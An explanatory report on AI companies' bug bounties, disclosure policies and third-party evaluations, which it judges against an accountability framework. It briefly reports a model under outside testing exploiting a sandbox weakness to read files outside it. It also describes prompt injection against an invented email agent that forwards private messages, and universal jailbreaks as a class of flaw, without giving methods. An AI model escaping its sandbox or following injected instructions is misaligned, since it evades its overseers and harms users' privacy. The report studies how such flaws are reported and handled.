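# Disclosure programmes and third-party audits as signs of accountability in AI companies

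## What are disclosure programmes, third-party audits and accountability?

AI companies open themselves to outsiders mainly through disclosure programmes and third-party examinations. Some run disclosure programmes, which are standing arrangements for receiving reports of flaws from outsiders or staff, or for publishing information about the company's own systems and failures. Some also let a third party examine their models or practices. The most demanding form of examination is the third-party audit, in which an independent body with access to non-public information checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria. Regulators, corporate buyers, journalists and the compilers of safety scorecards often take such arrangements as a sign that a company is accountable, meaning that it must explain its conduct to someone outside who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

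Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has both a bug bounty (a programme that pays for valid reports of flaws) and outside testers. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets a language model to break its maker's rules whatever the question. People apply to join, and those accepted get free access to a model with the company's live safeguards, plus a set of harmful biology questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic released its newest models, two versions of one underlying model, on 9 November 2026 and announced them in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside organisations tested the underlying model before release: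 the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the research organisation METR, and Frontier Design.

Outsiders can conclude little more from this than that a channel for reports exists, Anthropic promises money for at least one kind of flaw, and three organisations had some contact with the model before its public release. They do not learn how many jailbreaks people have reported or what Anthropic did about them, and they cannot find out by asking participants, because everyone who joins the bounty programme signs a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may mention the programme and their own part in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to describe any jailbreak, even one the company has already resolved.

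The outside tests leave a similar gap. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model released two months earlier, Anthropic reports that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and that outside evaluators' input contributed to the decision to launch. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.) Anthropic wrote that METR's findings agreed with its own low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. It also disclosed that an outside partner had watched the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. The disclosure is useful, but the same company engaged the testers, summarised their results and graded the incident.

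### Accountability as a relationship

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they possessed. The relationship has since almost reversed, and the authorities now owe an account to citizens. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens tells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to make the term useful again. He thinks it has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". People use it to mean transparency, fairness, efficiency or good behaviour, and nobody can check whether an organisation has all of those.

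His own definition is deliberately narrow. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, his word for the person or body the actor answers to, such as a minister, a journalist, a court or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

For AI companies, the difficult parts of this test are the obligation and the consequences. Bovens allows informal and even self-imposed obligations, and gives voluntary audits as his example, so a company does not fail the test just because its audit is voluntary. But he also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, and he rules out an actor who is free to give any account it pleases. A company that can cancel its audit when the results look bad comes uncomfortably close to having that freedom.

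Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a consequence is what separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. The forum does not have to impose one. The consequence can be ruinous publicity rather than a fine, and it can come from outside the forum. Audit offices, for example, usually expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on ministers. If explanation and debate were enough, a company that published a long system card and took questions about it would already be accountable. On Bovens's definition, it is not accountable unless somebody can make it face consequences for a bad answer. He also considers transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum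 has to scrutinise what an organisation makes public.

Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his definition can also apply to AI companies. Voters delegate power to officials and not to these companies, but accountability doesn't require delegation, since courts and professional bodies hold people to account without having delegated anything to them. Later writers have applied the definition to AI and made it stricter. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which concerns machine learning, the actor's obligation is enforceable, and a person harmed by blameworthy conduct almost always belongs to the forum and can demand an explanation. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of large language models, adds the standards against which the forum judges and requires every element to be present, which is difficult in a field with few settled standards.

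Timing is a further difficulty, because Bovens regards accountability as retrospective, meaning that actors explain what they have already done. He classes advice given before a decision as consultation or participation, though he admits that the line can be thin. Testing before a launch is close to that line. The testers' findings may improve the decision, but the testing counts as accountability only if the company then has to justify its decision to the testers or to someone else.

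### Three kinds of disclosure programme

The most familiar disclosure programmes take reports from outsiders. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a set of published rules for reporting security flaws to a company without payment, while a bug bounty pays for reports. Either can include a safe harbour, the company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith within its rules. Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments includes a disclosure policy with a reporting form, bounties run through the platform HackerOne, and a route for reporting safety issues.

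Other programmes take reports from staff. An employee who thinks that the company is hiding a danger or breaking its own policy needs a way to report it and some protection from retaliation, which companies set out in whistleblowing policies. A well-written policy may have little effect in practice. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI developers, rates the written quality of Meta's policy as reasonable, but the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company.

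The remaining kind is information the company itself publishes, including system cards, accounts of incidents, and safety frameworks. Safety frameworks are a company's policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.

Only published information is meant to leave the company. Reports from outsiders and staff go into it, and a bounty reverses Bovens's roles, because the outsider explains and the company judges. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks earn money at its "sole criteria and discretion". Bounties are still useful for finding flaws, but a company can repair a flaw without telling anyone, so a bounty alone does not show whether the company answers to anyone.

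### Evaluation, review and audit

People often use the terms for outside examination interchangeably. A third-party evaluation is a set of tests that people outside the company run on its model. A third-party review is an outsider's written judgement of the company's own safety report or evidence. A third-party audit, as defined above, is an independent check against stated criteria with access to non-public information, and audits vary in how much the auditor takes on trust. The work by METR and the UK institute that Anthropic and Help Net Security describe is evaluation, and calling it an audit of Anthropic would be a much stronger claim.

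In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for audits, not just more publication. A company has access to its systems but also a conflict of interest, while an outsider may be free of that conflict but often lacks access. Readers can rarely tell from published information exactly what conditions a company ran a test under, whether the result would hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Some secrecy is legitimate, because details of a safeguard can help people break it. They concede that an audit needs meaningful standards to check against and that deeper audits cost more.

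### From existence to accountability in six steps

Bovens's definition supplies the explanation and the consequence. Scope, access and publication matter too, because a forum that knows nothing has nothing to ask about. Put together, they give six steps:

1. The programme or audit exists.
2. Its scope covers the risk in question.
3. The outsider has enough access to find the problem and enough independence to report it.
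4. The findings leave the company.
5. The company answers them.
6. Someone can impose a consequence.

Larkfield, an invented company, sells an AI agent that reads and answers its customers' email. The agent is at risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a stranger's email might make the agent forward a customer's private messages. Larkfield has a bug bounty programme, and a researcher called Ines has found an attack that works.

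Larkfield's rules, however, cover only break-ins to its servers, and its staff close her report as out of scope. Real companies also use the name "safety bounty" for programmes that accept very different reports. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March would accept an attack like hers if it worked at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) runs a separate private programme for universal jailbreaks in biology, which requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement, and in July it doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic's model safety bounty covers little besides universal jailbreaks.

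Say that Larkfield widens its rules and accepts the report. Ines works from an ordinary customer account, so she can show that her attack succeeds, but she cannot see how many similar attacks Larkfield's filters stop or whether a criminal used hers first. Larkfield therefore hires a testing firm and gives it two weeks with the logs and an unfiltered copy of the model. The firm sees far more than Ines does, but it depends on Larkfield for its fee and next year's contract, and Larkfield has picked the dates and the questions. Brundage and colleagues describe much the same situation among real developers, who can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

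The firm finds that one attack in five gets through, but its contract allows it to publish only with Larkfield's approval. METR accepted a similar condition when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post and added that it was true of no other report on its website. The notice helps, but readers still cannot tell whether the approval requirement changed the post. In this example, Larkfield approves the whole report.

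Larkfield now has to answer. It could repair the agent without saying so, which would protect customers but leave everyone else unaware of why it had sold the agent in that state. Or it could announce a repair and ask people to believe it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes a real case. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI gave a reasonably specific answer, saying that it had addressed the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration to check. Larkfield does better by explaining publicly why its filters failed and having the firm repeat the attacks on the repaired agent.

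Even so, someone has to be able to impose consequences on Larkfield for a bad answer. Ines can embarrass the company, and Bovens would count that as a consequence if the company had something to lose by it. A hospital group that can cancel its contract after a bad report has more leverage, and a regulator that can fine the company has more still. If customers cannot easily leave, the press has moved on and no regulator can fine it, Larkfield has been open and responsive, but nobody has held it to account.

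A programme can fail at any step, and the chances of passing each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme which has passed one step always has an 80 per cent chance of passing the next. An existing programme then has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of passing the other five. The true figures surely vary by step and company, but even if the odds at each step are good, a programme's existence is weak evidence that it passes them all. The absence of a programme also doesn't show that a company is unaccountable, since a company with no bounty and no auditor may still answer to courts, regulators and customers.

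### Presence indicators

A presence indicator is a yes-or-no record of whether a programme or audit exists, which people use as a stand-in for accountability. Examples are whether a company runs a bug bounty and whether an outside body has tested its latest model. Larkfield could have earned a yes on the first before Ines wrote anything, and a yes on the second whatever the tests found.

People have sensible reasons for using such records, the most obvious being that they are easy to check. Anyone can find, in seconds, a small text file on Anthropic's website with a contact address for security reports, a link to its policy and an expiry date of 31 December 2026. Learning how the company handles those reports would take its cooperation and probably months. The existence of a programme is also public, while much else is under a non-disclosure agreement. A buyer can confirm that Anthropic's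 jailbreak bounty exists, but the people who know more about it have agreed not to discuss it.

Someone can also ask every company the same question and compare the answers, which is hard to do with test results that different outsiders obtained on different models under different terms. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Its panel grades companies on evidence, which goes well beyond a checklist, but it also considers whether they have particular programmes. It credits Meta with bounties that cover catastrophic risks and recommends that the Chinese developer Z.ai set up a whistleblower policy. Two companies that get the same tick on a checklist may still have quite different programmes, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their bounties. Checklists also go out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic stopped taking reports through its older, unpaid disclosure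 programme and sent researchers to its bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026), so a list from April would have directed them to a programme that no longer accepted reports.

Public comparison is convenient, but a better argument for it is that it may put pressure on the organisations compared. Bovens mentions school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK, who put their reports on individual schools online with figures that let parents, journalists and local councils compare a school with its neighbours. He knew of little evidence that many parents acted on the written reports, but head teachers still felt a growing obligation to account for themselves in public. However, the inspectors published their findings on each school, and a list of which schools had been inspected would have given head teachers much less to explain.

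## How can an outsider tell that a company runs a disclosure programme?

An outsider may find evidence of a company's disclosure programme in a small text file on its website, a listing on a bounty platform, a policy page, a "trust centre" or an archived copy of one of these. The evidence can be in one place and missing from the others, so whether an outsider finds it depends partly on where they look.

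### The security.txt file

The text file on Anthropic's website follows a standard called security.txt. Foudil and Shafranovich defined the format in *RFC 9116* because researchers who find a security flaw often do not know whom to tell. A company puts a plain text file named security.txt in a fixed folder on its website, so that people and programs can find it. The file must give a contact, which can be an email address, a phone number or a web page, and an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on the file. It may also link to the company's disclosure policy.

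A valid file therefore proves that somebody at the company published a contact and put a date on it, but not that anyone reads the messages. Foudil and Shafranovich warn that a file with out-of-date details may be worse than no file, because a report can reveal an unrepaired flaw to the wrong people. They also caution researchers against treating the file as permission to test the company's systems. By default it covers only the exact web domain it sits on, although a company may extend it to its products.

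AI companies fill in the file differently. Anthropic sends reports to a HackerOne form. In November 2025 OpenAI had a digitally signed file that pointed to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, but lacked the required expiry date. The policy link in the file of Together AI, which hosts AI models for other companies, leads to a privacy page. In February 2026 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, had a much longer file with an expiry date of 7 June, a list of exclusions and a list of rewards from $250 to $20,000. The company asked people to email jailbreaks and prompt injections to a separate safety address.

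Many security.txt files across the wider web are incomplete or out of date. HTTP Archive, a project that scans websites and reports on how people build them, found the file on just under 2 per cent of sites in 2025. A quarter of those files had no expiry date, the entry that is supposed to keep the file current, and only about a third linked to a policy. URIports scanned the top million domains for its *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) and found that 45 per cent of files had no expiry date and 13 per cent had already expired. The two scans covered different sites, and URIports sells a service that checks such files, so it has some interest in finding faults.

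A missing security.txt file is weak evidence too. In *Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025* (2025), a software maintainer found no file at 39 of 50 companies that use the maintainer's code. Some of the 39 may well have had another contact, though the maintainer had struggled to find the right one when writing to companies about a flaw the year before.

In January 2025, eight of the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, had a security.txt file but no public disclosure programme, according to Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025) in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*. The share of companies with at least one of the two had risen from 50 per cent in spring 2023 to 92.5 per cent, mostly because of new files. Over that period, 25 companies added a file and only ten added a programme. One company told the researchers that it had put up its file as a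 quick first step while its departments were still working out how to handle reports, and that its main aim was to comply with new EU law.

When researchers can't find a contact, they often guess one. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of login credentials that websites expose by accident, the researchers wrote to addresses such as security@ and webmaster@ as well as to any contact in a security.txt file. Neef and colleagues tried security@ at 26 German companies where they had found no security contact, and 12 of the messages bounced. A bounce shows that the address doesn't work. Silence is harder to interpret, because Neef and colleagues were sending a questionnaire and many security teams want their address used only for reports of flaws. Still, all four completed questionnaires in that round came from the ten addresses that the researchers had found in public.

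### Bounty platforms

A public listing on HackerOne, Bugcrowd or a similar platform is stronger evidence than a text file, because the company has had to write rules and an outsider can usually read which reports it accepts and what it pays.

The platforms also host programmes that most people can't see. According to HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs*, every programme there begins as private, visible only to hackers the company invites, and can stay private indefinitely. HackerOne recommends starting this way because a public launch can overwhelm a new team with reports. Other platforms have settings in between. Under Intigriti's *Program confidentiality levels*, for example, anyone can see that an "application" programme exists, but only researchers the company approves can see its detailed scope.

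*If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it* (2018), by a researcher who had reported flaws to private programmes, compared the bug bounty platforms to icebergs because only a tiny part of their activity was public. Invited hackers were not even allowed to mention that a private programme existed. A checklist can therefore record a "no" for a company that has a programme. That would misrepresent the company's security work, but it is arguably a fair record of its accountability, because the public can't ask about a programme it doesn't know exists.

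### Policy pages, trust centres and archived copies

A policy page should state what a company accepts, but its title can mislead. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, so someone who searched for "disclosure policy" could mistake it for a programme that receives reports. Programmes can also be easy to miss. Mistral AI, a French developer, links to its programme from a general contact page, between the address for privacy requests and the form for the sales team.

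A trust centre describes a company's internal security, privacy and compliance practices. A company can publish one without accepting any reports from outside, so a trust centre doesn't prove that a disclosure programme exists. It can still provide useful evidence if it lists confirmed flaws. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* commits the company to listing them on its trust portal under their CVE numbers, the security industry's identifiers for publicly known flaws. Such a list is evidence that at least some flaws led to a public answer, whereas a contact address is not.

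Archived copies, such as those in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, preserve a policy's wording on a given day, so comparing them can reveal changes the company never announced. However, archives don't capture every page, and if two captures made months apart differ, an outsider can tell only that the wording changed sometime between them.

### A count of 264 AI vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, combined all these kinds of evidence. Many firms call themselves AI companies with little basis, so the researchers took their sample from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner, using nine categories such as model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. Gartner's customers choose products from these lists and companies can challenge being left out, so Gartner has reason to keep them complete.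 The researchers merged duplicate entries, which left 264 companies, and assigned each to one category based on its core product. A company that sells both a foundation model and a code assistant, for example, counts as a model provider.

For each company, Piao and colleagues looked for a security.txt file, searched three bounty platforms, ran web searches and then checked the company's own website. They found a channel for reporting flaws at 168 companies and none at 96, two of which may have shut down. The search may have missed channels at a few of the 96, but they argue that a researcher with a flaw to report would probably struggle to find those channels too, which seems fair.

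They then coded the 168 policy documents. Earlier research had divided such policies into 12 elements, such as the systems in scope, the flaws that don't qualify and how the company sets rewards. Piao and colleagues expanded the list to 15 elements and identified 1,011 instances across the documents. They found 48 companies that explicitly mentioned AI flaws, and split the relevant text into 422 passages. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.) The first author coded the rest alone.

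Piao and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the companies had no channel, 16 per cent ran a VDP and 40 per cent ran a bounty. The other 21 companies, about 8 per cent, had no formal process and gave only an email address or similar contact. Ten of the bounties were private, so the researchers knew that they existed but not what they covered. They could not count private programmes that left no public trace. About a quarter of the companies without a channel had a trust centre or a security statement, which a careless checker could mistake for a programme.

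Results varied widely by type of company. Only 8 per cent of model providers had no channel, and 48 per cent mentioned AI flaws or put AI products in scope. Their policies were also the most complete, with a quarter covering all 15 elements, against 6 per cent of all the companies. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68 per cent had no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find such products harder to reach than a public chatbot, which would make the lack of channels less alarming. Companies that sell tools for building generative AI products were the most likely to have a policy that covered only conventional flaws (37 per cent).

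### The same companies under stricter definitions

The figures that Piao and colleagues collected support at least six estimates of the share of AI companies that run a disclosure programme.

| What counts as a programme | Companies | Share of 264 |
|---|---|---|
| Any way to report a flaw, including a bare contact address | 168 | 64% |
| A formal policy or a bounty | about 147 | 56% |
| A bounty, public or private | about 105 | 40% |
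| An explicit mention of AI flaws in the policy | 48 | 18% |
| A bounty with published rewards for AI flaws | 33 | 13% |
| Active encouragement of AI reports | 9 | 3% |

The rows aren't strict subsets of one another, because a company can mention AI flaws in an unpaid programme. The 18 per cent may also include companies that mention AI flaws only to refuse them, as the travel site Tripadvisor did when it declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible. The figures don't quite tally here either. Piao and colleagues put 46 companies in a group that deals with AI flaws in some constructive way and found seven more that reject them outright, which makes 53 rather than 48, though both numbers are close to a fifth of the companies.

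The nine companies in the last row are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Priceline, Mozilla, Atlassian and Skyscanner. They gave testers definitions, examples or guides, and most openly invited reports about AI. Another 29 companies, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, only added AI products or flaws to their existing lists.

Comparisons with other industries also depend on which programmes are counted. Piao and colleagues compare the 64 per cent of AI companies that have any disclosure channel with the 72 per cent of Fortune 100 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, that offer bounties. But the 64 per cent includes AI companies that offer only an email address. If only bounties are counted, the AI figure falls to 40 per cent and the gap grows from 8 percentage points to 32. Piao and colleagues think the likely cause of the gap is that many AI firms are young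 and put growth first.

The stricter definitions may also be too harsh on some companies. Of the companies with a channel, 115 had rules that did not mention AI, but these companies may still accept reports of AI flaws under their general terms. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to the forms that their customers' programmes use, so a researcher can report an AI flaw to a company that has never said whether it accepts them.

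These figures run to August 2025, and policies have been changing fast. In archived copies and platform change logs, Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes since 2018, most of them recent. Seven companies made such changes in 2023, at least twenty in 2024 and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), a poster presented in June, has the newest figures for AI companies, but it repeats the 64 and 18 per cent without a recount. OpenAI has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty, so at least one company would probably move up the table today.

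HackerOne announced that 1,121 of its customers' programmes included AI in their scope in 2025, a rise of 270 per cent in a year. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* describes the same figure more loosely, as covering programmes with AI in scope "or with a Valid AI Report", so a programme whose rules never mention AI counts if it accepted one valid AI report. This newer figure can't replace the 18 per cent, because HackerOne also serves car makers, banks and government agencies, but it does suggest that reports about AI are becoming ordinary business on the platform.

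### Which AI flaws companies accept

Piao and colleagues found 140 places where a policy put a particular kind of AI flaw in or out of scope, 94 in and 46 out. The split varied sharply with the kind of flaw. The table lists some of the most common kinds.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
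| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of 11 mentions and hallucinations in 1 of 7. These counts are more reliable than the percentages in the paper's text, where the acceptance rate for hallucinations is 17 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. But the counts are small, so a few companies changing their policies could reverse some of the results.

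Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that endanger their own property or their customers' data. Google, for example, says it is interested in model extraction because of the intellectual property in its models. Companies are much less willing to take reports of hallucinations and harmful answers, which mostly hurt the user or a third party. Whether a report is accepted can also depend on how the researcher labels the flaw. Ines, the researcher who attacked Larkfield's email agent, could describe her finding as a prompt injection, which 4 of 14 policies excluded, or as a way to read other people's private messages. Nine policies mentioned flaws in data access, and none excluded them.

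The problems that companies accept reports about also differ from those that tend to make the news. Piao and colleagues looked at about 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of these incidents, yet only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports about such content. The real mismatch is probably smaller, because the database relies heavily on press coverage, which favours these stories over a security flaw that a company quietly repaired.

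### Why companies turn AI reports away

The most common reason, which eight companies gave, is that the reporter can't show enough harm. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". This argument is reasonable when someone gets a chatbot to write a rude poem, because no other customer is worse off. It fails when the answer is dangerous, such as instructions for a biological weapon, because the victims would be people who never used the chatbot. It also fails when the model acts on messages from strangers, as Larkfield's agent does.

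Seven companies treat the behaviour as expected. Skyscanner, the flight search site, calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This is a fair answer to someone who reports a known quirk as a discovery, but a company may still have a duty to limit the damage from a fault it expects.

Five companies, including Meta, object that the flaw doesn't reproduce reliably. They have a point, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. But a company can set a minimum success rate, as OpenAI does in its Safety Bug Bounty, so the objection doesn't justify a blanket exclusion.

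OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "cannot be fixed directly", and Google warned that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. But a company can act on a report without fully fixing the flaw, for example by adding a filter or restricting what the model can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) records that Anthropic was offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in the same summer that Google's abuse programme excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI now pays for universal jailbreaks in biology as well. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI pays for every jailbreak that works once, so OpenAI and Google's argument still holds for ordinary jailbreaks, but it is much weaker for the most serious ones.

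Four more companies said that the risk was low. GitHub, which hosts software code, says it accepts a low risk to make its product easier to use. The risk may be low, but outsiders can't check that without the usage data, which GitHub holds.

Companies have another reason, more persuasive than most of these: the cost of reading every report. Anybody can get a bad answer from a chatbot in minutes, and a company that paid for each one would receive far more of them. Even the large German companies that Neef and colleagues surveyed complained of too little money and staff to handle ordinary security reports. Piao and colleagues therefore recommend a separate channel for safety reports, which would at least let companies follow trends, and don't ask them to put harmful content in scope for bounties. Eight companies, including OpenAI, already had something similar in 2025, such as a web form or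 a safety email address, and paid nothing for the reports they received through it.

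## What happens after someone reports a flaw?

Once a researcher sends in a report, the company's staff decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is, what to pay for it, whether to fix it and when the researcher may tell anyone. The company makes nearly all of these decisions alone, and a report can stop at any of them.

### From submission to publication

The channel someone chooses can determine how a company handles their report before anyone has judged the flaw. Anthropic's security bounty accepts flaws in infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address. The company's model safety bounty pays for universal jailbreaks, but only to people it has already accepted. Someone who finds a jailbreak without having applied can still send it in, with no promise of payment. Choosing the wrong programme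 matters less at OpenAI, because the teams behind its security and safety bounties sort reports together, and OpenAI may move a report from one programme to the other.

Staff then triage the report, checking that the flaw is in scope, that nobody has reported it before and that they can reproduce it. Companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Meta alone decides what counts as a duplicate and accepts no obligation to share details of the earlier report, so a researcher whose report it rejects as a duplicate has no way to check. Anthropic has warned that it will probably close many reports about one weakness in Claude Code, its coding agent, because it is already working on a general fix. A general fix is a sensible way to deal with related flaws, but later reporters may get nothing for good work.

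Reported flaws are harder to reproduce in a language model than in ordinary software. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, even a well-written report with a clear video sometimes isn't enough to reproduce the flaw. Closely related models respond differently, and later training can make a flaw disappear and then return. Because answers vary from one attempt to the next, Google's staff can't always tell whether the report is wrong, they are testing it wrongly, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred attempts. If it does appear that rarely, staff who tried 20 times would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing it, and they would need about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance.

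OpenAI's rule that an attack on an agent must work at least half the time removes most of this labour, since five attempts would miss such a flaw only about 3 per cent of the time. But the rule also excludes less reliable attacks that could still do damage. At Larkfield, the invented email company, one attack in five got through. At that rate, a criminal who sent a thousand emails would succeed about 200 times.

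Triage teams also have to handle large numbers of reports written with AI. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes how Google cut its standard rewards for Chrome flaws because AI tools make it easy to produce detailed reports of little value. Researchers told SecurityWeek that some Chrome rewards fell to a tenth of their old level. The Internet Bug Bounty, which several companies jointly fund, temporarily stopped taking reports. Anthropic may close AI-written reports of theoretical flaws, and it asks everyone for a working demonstration. These rules save staff time but probably also discourage some newcomers with real findings.

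If a report passes triage, someone rates its severity. xAI shares a bounty programme with the social network X, and X's rules on HackerOne describe a five-by-five grid that combines impact and likelihood using X's own data. Researchers can't see that data, so a dispute over likelihood is hard to win. Google sets rewards by the type of flaw and the importance of the product, then adjusts them for the quality of the report. The Future of Life Institute gives the multipliers as 0.8, 1 and 1.2, so a $10,000 reward would become $8,000 for a poor report and $12,000 for an exceptional one.

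Payment for a reported flaw remains at the company's discretion. xAI accepted no obligation to reward any submission, and its terms limited the damages a researcher could recover to $200, even if xAI broke the terms. The file containing these terms expired in June 2026. Meta cancels a reward that the researcher hasn't claimed within six months.

A company may pay for a report without fixing the flaw. Anthropic, for example, may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. Warning customers is better than saying nothing, and may be the right response to some risks, but it leaves customers to protect themselves.

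Publication is the last step, and some reports are never published. Under X's rules, a researcher who publishes before X closes the report loses the right to a reward. X doesn't publish the reports it classes as merely informative, and it considers publishing "exceptional" ones case by case.

### What five companies offer

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies' bounties in its July 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June. It identified no public bounty at four of them: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Mistral's contact page does, however, link to a programme for reporting flaws. The other five companies run programmes on quite different terms. The table lists these terms, taken from the companies' own pages where possible and otherwise from the index and press reports.

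| Programme | What it accepts | Who may take part | Top reward | Promised response | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | None stated | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Open | Not in the policy text | Acknowledgement in three business days | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
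| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | None stated | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents and other abuse risks | Open | $7,500 | None stated | Not in the announcement |
| Google, AI products | Security and abuse flaws, no jailbreaks | Open | $20,000 | "Promptly" | Researcher chooses, after notice |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, including leaks of training data | Open from age 14 | $30,000 | No fixed time | After a "reasonable time" |
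| X and xAI | Conventional security flaws, no model behaviour | Open | $20,000 | First reply in two business days | After X closes the report |

"Open" has exceptions, mostly for people in countries under US sanctions.

The index differs from the companies' own pages in several places. It lists OpenAI's biology bounty as public, although people could join only by invitation or application. It omits OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which anybody can enter and which opened ten weeks before the evidence deadline. Its summary lists Meta's bounties as covering catastrophic risks, but its detailed grading sheet limits Meta's programme to privacy and security, which matches Meta's own rules. Since the index appeared, OpenAI has turned the biology bounty from a contest about one model, GPT-5.5, into an ongoing private programme.

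The largest rewards go to very specific findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full $25,000 only to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions in a fresh conversation without triggering its moderation system. Someone who got four answers might receive a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion. The test is demanding, but its clear pass mark avoids arguments about how severe a flaw is.

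Google, Meta and xAI pay nothing for reports of most other model behaviour that worries the public. OpenAI will consider rewards outside its listed categories if a flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. That exception is useful but excludes problems that only further research on the model could solve.

### Who decides when to publish

Google's slogan for its approach is "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers choose when and how to publish, though Google asks for reasonable notice and its staff often comment on drafts. Researchers who don't give Google time to fix the flaw lose their claim to a reward, but they can still publish if they care more about warning people than about the money.

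Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak programmes give up the choice to go public when they join. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", which presumably means that participants can't reveal that OpenAI ignored them. The companies have a serious reason for secrecy. A universal jailbreak for biology could help someone build a weapon, and publishing it before the company has a defence would be reckless. Google can be more relaxed about secrecy partly because its bounty excludes jailbreaks.

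The danger is a much better reason for secrecy before a fix than for the secrecy Anthropic also requires afterwards. Some details may still be risky after a fix, since a variation on an old attack might defeat the new filter. But the companies could let participants publish the number of jailbreaks they found, the dates and a general description of the weakness without showing anyone how to carry out an attack.

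Anthropic's security bounty has milder terms. The company supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for responding. Many security researchers give a company 90 days and then publish regardless, which gives the company a reason to act quickly. Anthropic also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Its model safety bounty has no such exception, although a jailbreak that works on Claude may well work on a competitor's model.

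### Safe harbour

Testing someone else's system can be illegal. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted material. A safe harbour is supposed to remove researchers' fear of legal action.

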